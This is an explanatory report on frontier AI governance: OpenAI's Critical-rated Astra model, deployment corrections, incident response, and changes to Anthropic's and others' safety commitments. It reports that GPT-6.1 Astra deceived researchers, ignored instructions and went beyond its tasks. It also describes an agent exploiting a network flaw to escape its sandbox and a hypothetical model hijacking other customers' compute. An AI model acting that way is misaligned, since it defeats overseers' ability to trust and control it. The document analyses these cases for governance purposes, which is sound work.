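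Fortune read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical. That is the natural reading, but the text leaves room for dispute about when the duty began. OpenAI didn't formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September. On a narrow reading, it had no duty to halt before then, and only needed to have specified the right standards by that date. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. It would make little sense to require this but allow weeks of unrestricted training while staff finalized a rating they expected.

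It is also unclear when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. By 7 August it had security requirements it could use to decide which work to pause. But on 18 August it described stronger requirements that it had defined over the preceding weeks and had only started to put in place. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in the meantime. The framework's examples of safeguards and security controls are for High, and OpenAI released Astra without adding a Critical equivalent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company met a standard designed for Critical models or applied the best controls it could prepare in time.

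Continuing some work can be reconciled with the text if OpenAI's internal requirements already amounted to a Critical standard, but it conflicts with the simplest reading of the promise, which is that the company would stop, write the standard and then resume. OpenAI had a good practical reason not to stop everything, because staff can't test a model's safeguards without running the model, and it gave priority to moving safety work onto the more secure systems. The framework could have made an exception for such work, but it didn't, so OpenAI had to decide for itself what "further development" covered while its most important project was waiting.

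OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. It hadn't firmly promised this, but the revision concerned the part of the framework it needed in August.

The release followed the required procedure. An internal report on the safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. Before the release on 3 September, the public had only the summary of 1 September to examine. The full system card came out on the day of the release.

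### The disputed preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first warning about Astra. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its sale of shares to the public.

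"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report that the team had been disbanded. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams were responsible for the separate risks, so the dispute is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a preparedness team.

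The change doesn't by itself violate the framework, which makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging capabilities and safeguards. Specialists in existing teams may also know the models better. But the risks overlap. Astra's hacking ability mattered partly because a misaligned model could use it to escape control, and in May OpenAI had failed to connect warning signs that different staff had seen. Somebody needs to consider all the risks together, presumably Jain under the new arrangement. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, adds that OpenAI had already disbanded its teams for AGI readiness and mission alignment, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. OpenAI was therefore handling its first Critical model during considerable change among the people responsible for safety.

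### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for the previous generation. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

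OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

These failures concern what the model is inclined to do, while the framework's thresholds measure what it is able to do. They can still be a reason to withhold a model, because the framework also covers severe harm that a highly capable model might cause on its own. Alignment results for one version also should not be assumed to hold for the next. Less than four weeks after OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far, it found the next version unfit for release.

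Cancelling the launch is better evidence of restraint than the August delay, which ended with Astra on sale within a month. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, apparently without an accident forcing it to. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up less by holding back an improved version than it would have by withholding its only leading model. The cancellation also did not remove the risks of keeping the model inside the company, such as theft of its weights.

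## Restricting or withdrawing a model after release

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without disrupting customers, because nobody outside the company was using it yet. After a release, people depend on the model and some harm may already have happened, so the developer has fewer good choices.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out what a developer could do if a released model proves dangerous. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and adapted the methods cybersecurity teams use to respond to break-ins. They define a deployment correction as a restriction that a developer places on a released model because of a dangerous ability, behaviour or use.

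### How a danger comes to light

A danger can appear after release because tests missed it, or because something has since made the model more capable. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the second case with a hypothetical company that lets customers send more prompts per hour. Agent software that used to stall after a few minutes can now run without interruption. People use it to destabilise a small country's government and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company learns of the campaign against the government from investigative journalists.

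OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists several other ways the company might hear of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, user complaints and regulators. These sources give very different amounts of warning. A researcher who privately reports a new jailbreak may give the company time to block it before anyone abuses it, while a news report about an attack comes too late for the victims. New agent software that makes an old model dangerous may be the hardest to notice, because its makers may not realise it has that effect.

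Monitoring produces many false alarms when serious misuse is rare. Suppose 20 of a product's 10 million daily conversations are serious attempts at misuse. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will raise about 1,019 alerts a day, of which 19 are real. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously, and a company can't withdraw its model after every alert. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering an answer, and a high one for shutting the model down.

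A developer may also look for problems in the wrong places. Other companies sometimes host its model on their own servers, where the developer may be unable to monitor it. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve published safety frameworks scored near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and that companies concentrate on risk categories they have already defined.

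### From tighter filters to deletion

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 measures, from blocking one user to physically destroying the systems that hold a model. The table shows the main options from mildest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for a well-prepared company that has already decided to act.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to users | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
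| Tighter filters | Minutes for an existing filter, days for a new one | More refusals of harmless requests | Answers the model has already given |
| Limits on some users or functions | Minutes | Wrongly blocked accounts; a slower or less useful product | Anything those users have already obtained |
| Suspension of fine-tuning | Minutes for new jobs; longer to find and withdraw altered versions | Customers can't adapt the model and may lose versions they paid for | Harm that altered versions have already done |
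| Return to an earlier version | Hours, if the old version is ready to run | Lost abilities; applications that stop working | Any flaw that the old version shares |
| Full withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Loss of the service, which could be dangerous in a hospital | Past misuse; copies outside the company's control |
| Deletion of the weights | Hours to weeks, including backups | Permanent loss of the model | Stolen or published copies |

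Filters are quick to add because they don't change the model, but anyone who gets past them can still use the dangerous ability. Training the model to refuse takes longer and usually leaves the ability in place too.

Limits on users can be more precise. A developer can keep a list of vetted customers, such as emergency services, and keep serving them while cutting off everyone else. This fails if attackers can take over the vetted accounts. In another of the paper's invented cases, a company withdraws its model from everyone for that reason.

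Returning to an earlier version is a good response to a bad update, because the developer already has experience with the older model. It is much less useful when the danger comes from a new jailbreak or tool that also works on older models. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and won't restore any predecessor until it has checked whether that predecessor could do the same. A developer that relies on rollback therefore needs to keep old versions ready to run and test them for the new danger before switching.

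Companies have fully withdrawn models before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in March 2016 because of its toxic output. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days in November 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that more products depend on. Both cases also involved embarrassing output, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if its main product turned out to be dangerous.

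Deleting the weights prevents anyone from stealing them from the company later. But investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong, and deletion doesn't remove copies that thieves already have. Deletion makes most sense after the investigation, if the company sees no safe use for the model.

Even a fast response may come too late to contain the harm. If a user has designed a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, closing the account may be enough as long as the design hasn't spread. If the user has already circulated it, the company can only stop others from using the model to do the same.

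The speed of the switch is usually less important than the time before anyone uses it:

harm before the correction = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose a flaw leads to three serious cases of misuse a week, and the company takes 14 days to notice it, two days to decide what to do and an hour to act. About seven cases will occur in that time. Eliminating the final hour would prevent almost none of them, but noticing the flaw in seven days would prevent three.

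OpenAI's response to an escape in September 2026 shows that stopping a model can take much longer than detecting the problem, although this was a research model that was not on sale. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a training task on 20 September exploited a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after another two and a half hours. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

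OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports. An eleven-day pause in internal work is expensive, but it doesn't interrupt service for customers. Pausing a public product for that long would be much harder to accept, and the company would probably want more evidence first.

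### What to prepare before release

Much of the 2023 proposal concerns work that a developer should finish before launch. The developer should decide what evidence will trigger a correction, write a response plan, and train staff to use it. In one example, the trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation. These limits stay in place until the developer has fixed the problem or removed the ability, but the plan sets no deadline.

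The plan also has to specify who can restrict or shut down the model. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line. In their scenario about the hijacked requests, the chief executive is asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for permission. Giving several people this power makes a missed emergency less likely but a needless shutdown more likely. For a widely used model, a reasonable compromise would be to let many people impose a short restriction but require senior approval to extend it.

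Some responses should be automatic because a person would be too slow. For example, a filter has to block a dangerous answer before the user reads it. Automatic shutdowns are riskier, since attackers could trigger them. The same scenario includes a rule that cuts off most users if users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Pranksters or a competitor could trigger that rule by leaving enough bad ratings.

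The developer should also use its customer contracts to reserve the right to restrict the model, make exceptions to its guarantees of uninterrupted service, and set refund terms in advance. Otherwise, fear of breaking a contract could push the developer to restore a dangerous model too soon. Customers whose work affects safety should have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The paper recommends extensive testing after a withdrawal, ideally with outsiders, and an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe.

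The main obstacle is commercial. A company that withdraws its model loses money and perhaps customers, while competitors may keep selling models with the same flaw. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and only one company acts, attackers can move to the other four. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to warn one another and governments about such problems, and suggest that regulation may be needed to make developers cooperate. They base the proposal on practice in other industries, and their examples of severe AI incidents are hypothetical, so nobody knows how well the process would work for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

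Later work has mostly extended the proposal. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats the measures as a spectrum of options that developers can combine, and adds that they depend on continuous logging and on thresholds set in advance. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue that governments should know before a crisis who would detect a runaway model, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers they would need to shut the model down, including powers over companies that rent out computers.

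Mengesha and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which researchers judged how useful various government powers would be in imagined crises. The researchers judged that the power to contain a deployed model would decisively change the outcome, without severe side effects, in 32% of the scenarios, the highest share for any power they rated. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 powers, with at most two ratings for each, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers as illustrative. The result is still a reason for governments not to leave withdrawal entirely to developers.

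### What developers promise

OpenAI's governance framework summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it if necessary and determine its cause, scope and impact. Afterwards they work on longer-term fixes, may review what they have learned, and check whether they must tell the authorities, sometimes within a legal deadline.

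This is a sensible order of work, but it gives outsiders little idea of what OpenAI would do to a released model. In that part of the framework, OpenAI doesn't mention returning to an earlier version or withdrawing a model, and it sets no level of danger at which either would become mandatory. It could therefore respond to a very serious incident by only slightly improving a filter and still be following its plan.

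According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said in November 2026 that AI agents and human reviewers look for users who are misusing its public models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or copying the models' abilities without permission. They also look for misbehaviour by the models. Because they work after the event, they can combine evidence from several accounts. This could expose someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, which a filter that judges one conversation at a time would probably miss. The drawback is that the user already has the answers by the time the agents or reviewers detect the misuse.

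OpenAI also promises to investigate any failure of its safeguards, even if it caused no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September the company disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

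Harmless failures are worth investigating because the next one may do damage. But the group that settles disputes over disclosure also advises OpenAI on whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. Its members might have to decide whether to publicise a failure of safeguards they had judged adequate. Adding an outside member with the right to insist on publication would make the promise of disclosure more convincing.

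### When anyone can download the weights

Restricting or withdrawing a model does not work well once its developer has published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can close its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them. The developer can also publish a safer version, but someone misusing the old one has no reason to switch.

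In the earlier example, the company stopped the misuse after about seven cases. With published weights, three cases a week would add up to 156 in a year and continue for as long as people used the model. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so a developer of a closed model can count on its planned corrections only while its weights are secure.

One developer's release can also weaken another's safeguards. In one of the 2023 scenarios, attackers use a model with leaked weights to write jailbreaks for a different company's closed model. They find new ones faster than the company can block them, so it has to withdraw its model.

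Testing before a model's weights are published therefore has to cover dangers that monitoring might otherwise catch later, so adversarial fine-tuning is especially important for these models. A developer can also offer the model through its own servers for several months first, to see which jailbreaks people find and what agent software they build. It can still decide not to publish the weights during that time. The trial would reveal much less about what attackers could do by retraining the model, and nothing about tools that people invent afterwards.

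There are good reasons to publish weights despite all this. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model without asking permission. Having the weights let Dombrowski and colleagues measure how much danger refusals were hiding in Meta's models. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patients' records to another company. Responsible users also benefit because the model can't be recalled. They keep it if its developer closes or changes its mind, or if a government intervenes, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

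The added danger may also be small if similar models are already available. OpenAI used this reasoning when it published gpt-oss. The argument is strongest for a model that is well below every threshold, or that is no better than existing open models even after serious attempts to make it dangerous. It doesn't apply to the first published model with a dangerous new ability, because no comparable model is available yet.

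## Promises to pause, and the conditions attached to them

Nobody can recall stolen or published weights, so a developer's most protective option is to stop before it builds or releases a dangerous model. Several companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. The main dispute is whether a company should keep that promise if its competitors carry on.

### What a promise to stop can achieve

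By the time a company discovers that a model is dangerous, stopping is usually expensive. If the company has promised in advance to stop, going ahead has drawbacks too. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that a company which released a model without the promised protections would attract public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Actually pausing would also credibly signal that the company thinks the danger is serious.

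The promise to pause also gives safety work a deadline. Karnofsky (2026) describes this effect at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. To make its filters hard to jailbreak, the company needed engineers to build them into its products, other staff to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partner companies to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very like its policy.

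He thinks staff made that effort mostly because they knew the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, and less because of the threat of a halt. If he is right, a company could drop the promise to stop and keep much of the benefit. But Anthropic's staff did this work while the promise was in force, so the company's experience is not enough to separate the two effects.

Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it promised. This works best for public releases. Outsiders are much less likely to notice if a company continues a training run it said it would stop.

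### The problem with stopping alone

The objection to such promises is that they bind only the companies that make them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and each of two rivals has a 3% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

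1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 6.9%

If the careful developer stops for the year and its rivals don't change, the total risk falls to 5.9%, so stopping alone still helps a little. It does harm only if it makes the rivals more dangerous or prevents some safety research that would have protected everyone. In this example, each rival's risk would have to rise from 3% to more than about 3.5%. That could happen if the rivals gained the careful company's customers and felt less pressure to match its standards, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

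Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would rather race than stop together, a voluntary agreement won't solve the problem, because they won't sign it.

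### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its original policy, Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions to this commitment grew.

| Version | Promise | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if the required protections aren't ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
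| October 2024 | The same | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections; Anthropic would then also press the US government to act |
| February 2026 (version 3) | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | None needed, because the general promise has gone |

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic assumed it would need strong protections and could lower them if a rival didn't match them. In Version 3, it commits to weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change applied to the protections it would need for more capable models, while those already in place stayed.

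Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but it also couldn't prove to other companies or governments that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And it might be impossible for one company to meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND describes its top level of protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

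Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy would require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached its next thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. He saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed the thresholds. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

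His account is good evidence that the old promise could distort Anthropic's judgement. Instead of removing the consequence, Anthropic could have kept it and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3, Anthropic still makes that decision itself.

Karnofsky also argues that difficult goals people might achieve motivate them more than unrealistic ones, just as a runner goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic's new roadmap therefore contains goals that staff think they can reach. This is a sensible way to plan work, but the pace of development is no longer tied to the level of risk. A company could meet every goal on such a roadmap and still have a model it can't make safe.

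### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some critics saw the change as a broken promise. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had relied on it when making career decisions. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that its exceptions were public. METR's 2023 proposal had suggested a similar exception. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had firmly committed to pause unilaterally. He has asked for more detail about who promised what, and says he has seen little.

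Anyone who read Anthropic's 2024 policy closely could have seen that it didn't require a pause in every circumstance. It made an exception for when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. But in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause rather than invoking the exception and naming such a rival. A reader who had accepted the exception could still reasonably feel misled.

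The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul pledge to halt if it couldn't contain a model's risks. That pledge left companies much discretion, but it made no exception for when competitors were careless.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute exception to drop their own promises as soon as those became inconvenient. Changing the policy early at least avoids the appearance of rewriting the rules to release a particular model, but it also means that nobody got to see whether Anthropic would have kept its promise.

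Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its exception, or dropped the promise openly. Using the exception, they thought, would have given the company an incentive to play down the risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, partly because they had already doubted that it would pause. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it goes ahead.

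They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting this would attract less attention than a broken promise. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They argue that Anthropic could have made promises that were easy to keep and didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, the company should push harder for regulation.

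### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
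| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its protections match or exceed theirs overall | Anthropic has to judge its rivals' protections as well as it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Doesn't necessarily require a delay |

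The promise to wait while in the lead can last only as long as the lead does. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed ten months to finish its protections, it could resume after about four months. It would have used its lead for safety, but the protections would still be unfinished.

A single competitor with weak protections can also remove Anthropic's duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are about to build highly capable models at the same time, and one of the three has weak protections. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic thinks pausing alone in this situation would do harm, so the gap is deliberate. The situation is also likely, given how many companies are near the frontier.

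Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are behind or strong evidence that they are careful, so doubt about them lets it carry on. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, which isn't surprising when companies keep their best models private. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic treated doubt about Claude Opus 4 as a reason to add protections.

These conditions became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that it did so partly because of models it had yet to build. If one of those models is imminent, whether the rule for a leader requires Anthropic to delay depends on how close its competitors are, which the public can't easily judge.

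In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy requires nothing before a release. This is slightly overstated, because the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions. But outside the situations in the appendix, the policy doesn't specify how safe a model has to be for the officer to approve its deployment.

Anthropic can still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and since April 2026 its policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. But that wording gives outsiders no way to show that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

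### Marginal risk and OpenAI's clause

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer releases a system rated High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

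These limits are useful because they stop OpenAI from acting on a rumour or lowering its standards secretly. However, OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, and the requirement to remain more protective than the rival may not be hard to meet. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could cut its own figure to 50% and still meet it. The rule against raising overall risk would have to prevent such a large reduction.

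That rule relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other systems already pose. The reasoning is sound when a malicious user could get the same help just as easily elsewhere, because withholding it would inconvenience honest customers without preventing the harm.

But it can give the wrong answer when several companies use it at once. Imagine two models, either of which would give an attacker a 10% chance of success, and suppose that using both is no better than using one. While the other model is available, each adds nothing:

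marginal risk of each model = 10% − 10% = 0

Both companies can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the attacker would have no chance if neither model existed. Both would have to withdraw their models to remove the risk, so marginal-risk reasoning is a poor substitute for coordination.

Anthropic has adopted some rules that require it to disclose when it uses this reasoning, though they don't stop it from going ahead. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn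 the public and encourage regulation.

### Changes that companies don't announce

Anthropic announced publicly that it had dropped its promise to pause. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how often companies change smaller commitments without telling readers.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from the seven developers with at least two versions. For each commitment in the older text, Zhu recorded whether the newer one kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. A change counted if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what the consequence would be. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn of the change and its direction.

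For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 changes:

| How the company's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned it only in general terms | 134 | 34% |
| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

A reader therefore couldn't properly identify 64% of the changes from the company's account. The share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. The four remaining pairs were from xAI, which had published no account of its revisions.

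Some of the changes that the companies did not mention were important. Google removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, leaving no number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Its 2025 framework made this access discretionary, but OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the framework's twelve changelog entries.

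Version 3 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 changes: 56 weakened, removed or moved an existing commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 added something new. Anthropic left 27 of the changes out of its account of the revision, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up comparisons for five of its revisions, but not for this one, which is the largest.

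Zhu's finding that 75% of changes were weakenings counts only changes to existing commitments, 230 of 306. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all changes. A new commitment doesn't necessarily compensate for a lost one, but the additions were substantial.

The coding has limits too. Zhu designed the rules and made the final decisions. Versions of Claude did much of the first coding and all of the repeat checks, so Anthropic's models helped assess Anthropic's policy. Agreement was high on which changes mattered and which way they went, but lower on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms. The study also gives equal weight to every change, whether it removes a minor reporting duty or a promise to halt. Its count is best read as evidence that readers can't rely on companies' summaries. A marked-up text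 would solve most of that problem with little effort.

### Coordinated pausing

If the trouble with stopping alone is that others continue, an obvious answer is to stop together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a way to do this, triggered by dangerous-capability evaluations. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises the steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
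2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

If developers all paused work on similar models whenever one model failed an evaluation, much of the penalty for reporting a dangerous result would disappear, because the company that reported it wouldn't lose ground to its competitors. Limiting the pause to similar models should also make it easier to accept than a general halt. But developers would have to agree on what counts as similar, and the leading company would still have a reason to avoid finding dangerous capabilities, since it might have the most to lose from a pause. Independent testers would therefore be essential.

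The arrangement may also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to restrict output, whatever the justification. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

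| Form of the pause | How it would work | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | The companies bind themselves to pause together | High |
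| Law | Congress requires developers to stop at certain thresholds | Largely disappears |

For a pause to work, companies would want firm commitments, checks on one another and penalties for cheating. All of these create legal danger because they are evidence of an agreement. A voluntary pause avoids that danger because it gives no company an assurance that the others will stop.

Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case, even if a court were willing to consider it. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, since most of the people at risk aren't party to any deal. But finding out could take years of litigation and expose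 companies to triple damages, so their lawyers may advise against signing. He recommends that the government issue guidance on safety agreements, with narrow conditions so that companies can't use the agreements to hide ordinary collusion.

### Proposals to slow down together

A few months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic began to argue for a joint slowdown. In a post of 4 June 2026, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, it said the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that society and alignment research could catch up. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow or halt its own development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It wanted several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with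 agreement on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but not for an immediate pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of ability.

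In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

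Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators could see training runs that the public can't, which would make later promises easier to verify. But the limits on progress would still depend on others, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded from the company's October share offering documents that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own.

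The same documents describe a commercial reason for Anthropic not to slow down. Mowshowitz reads them to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

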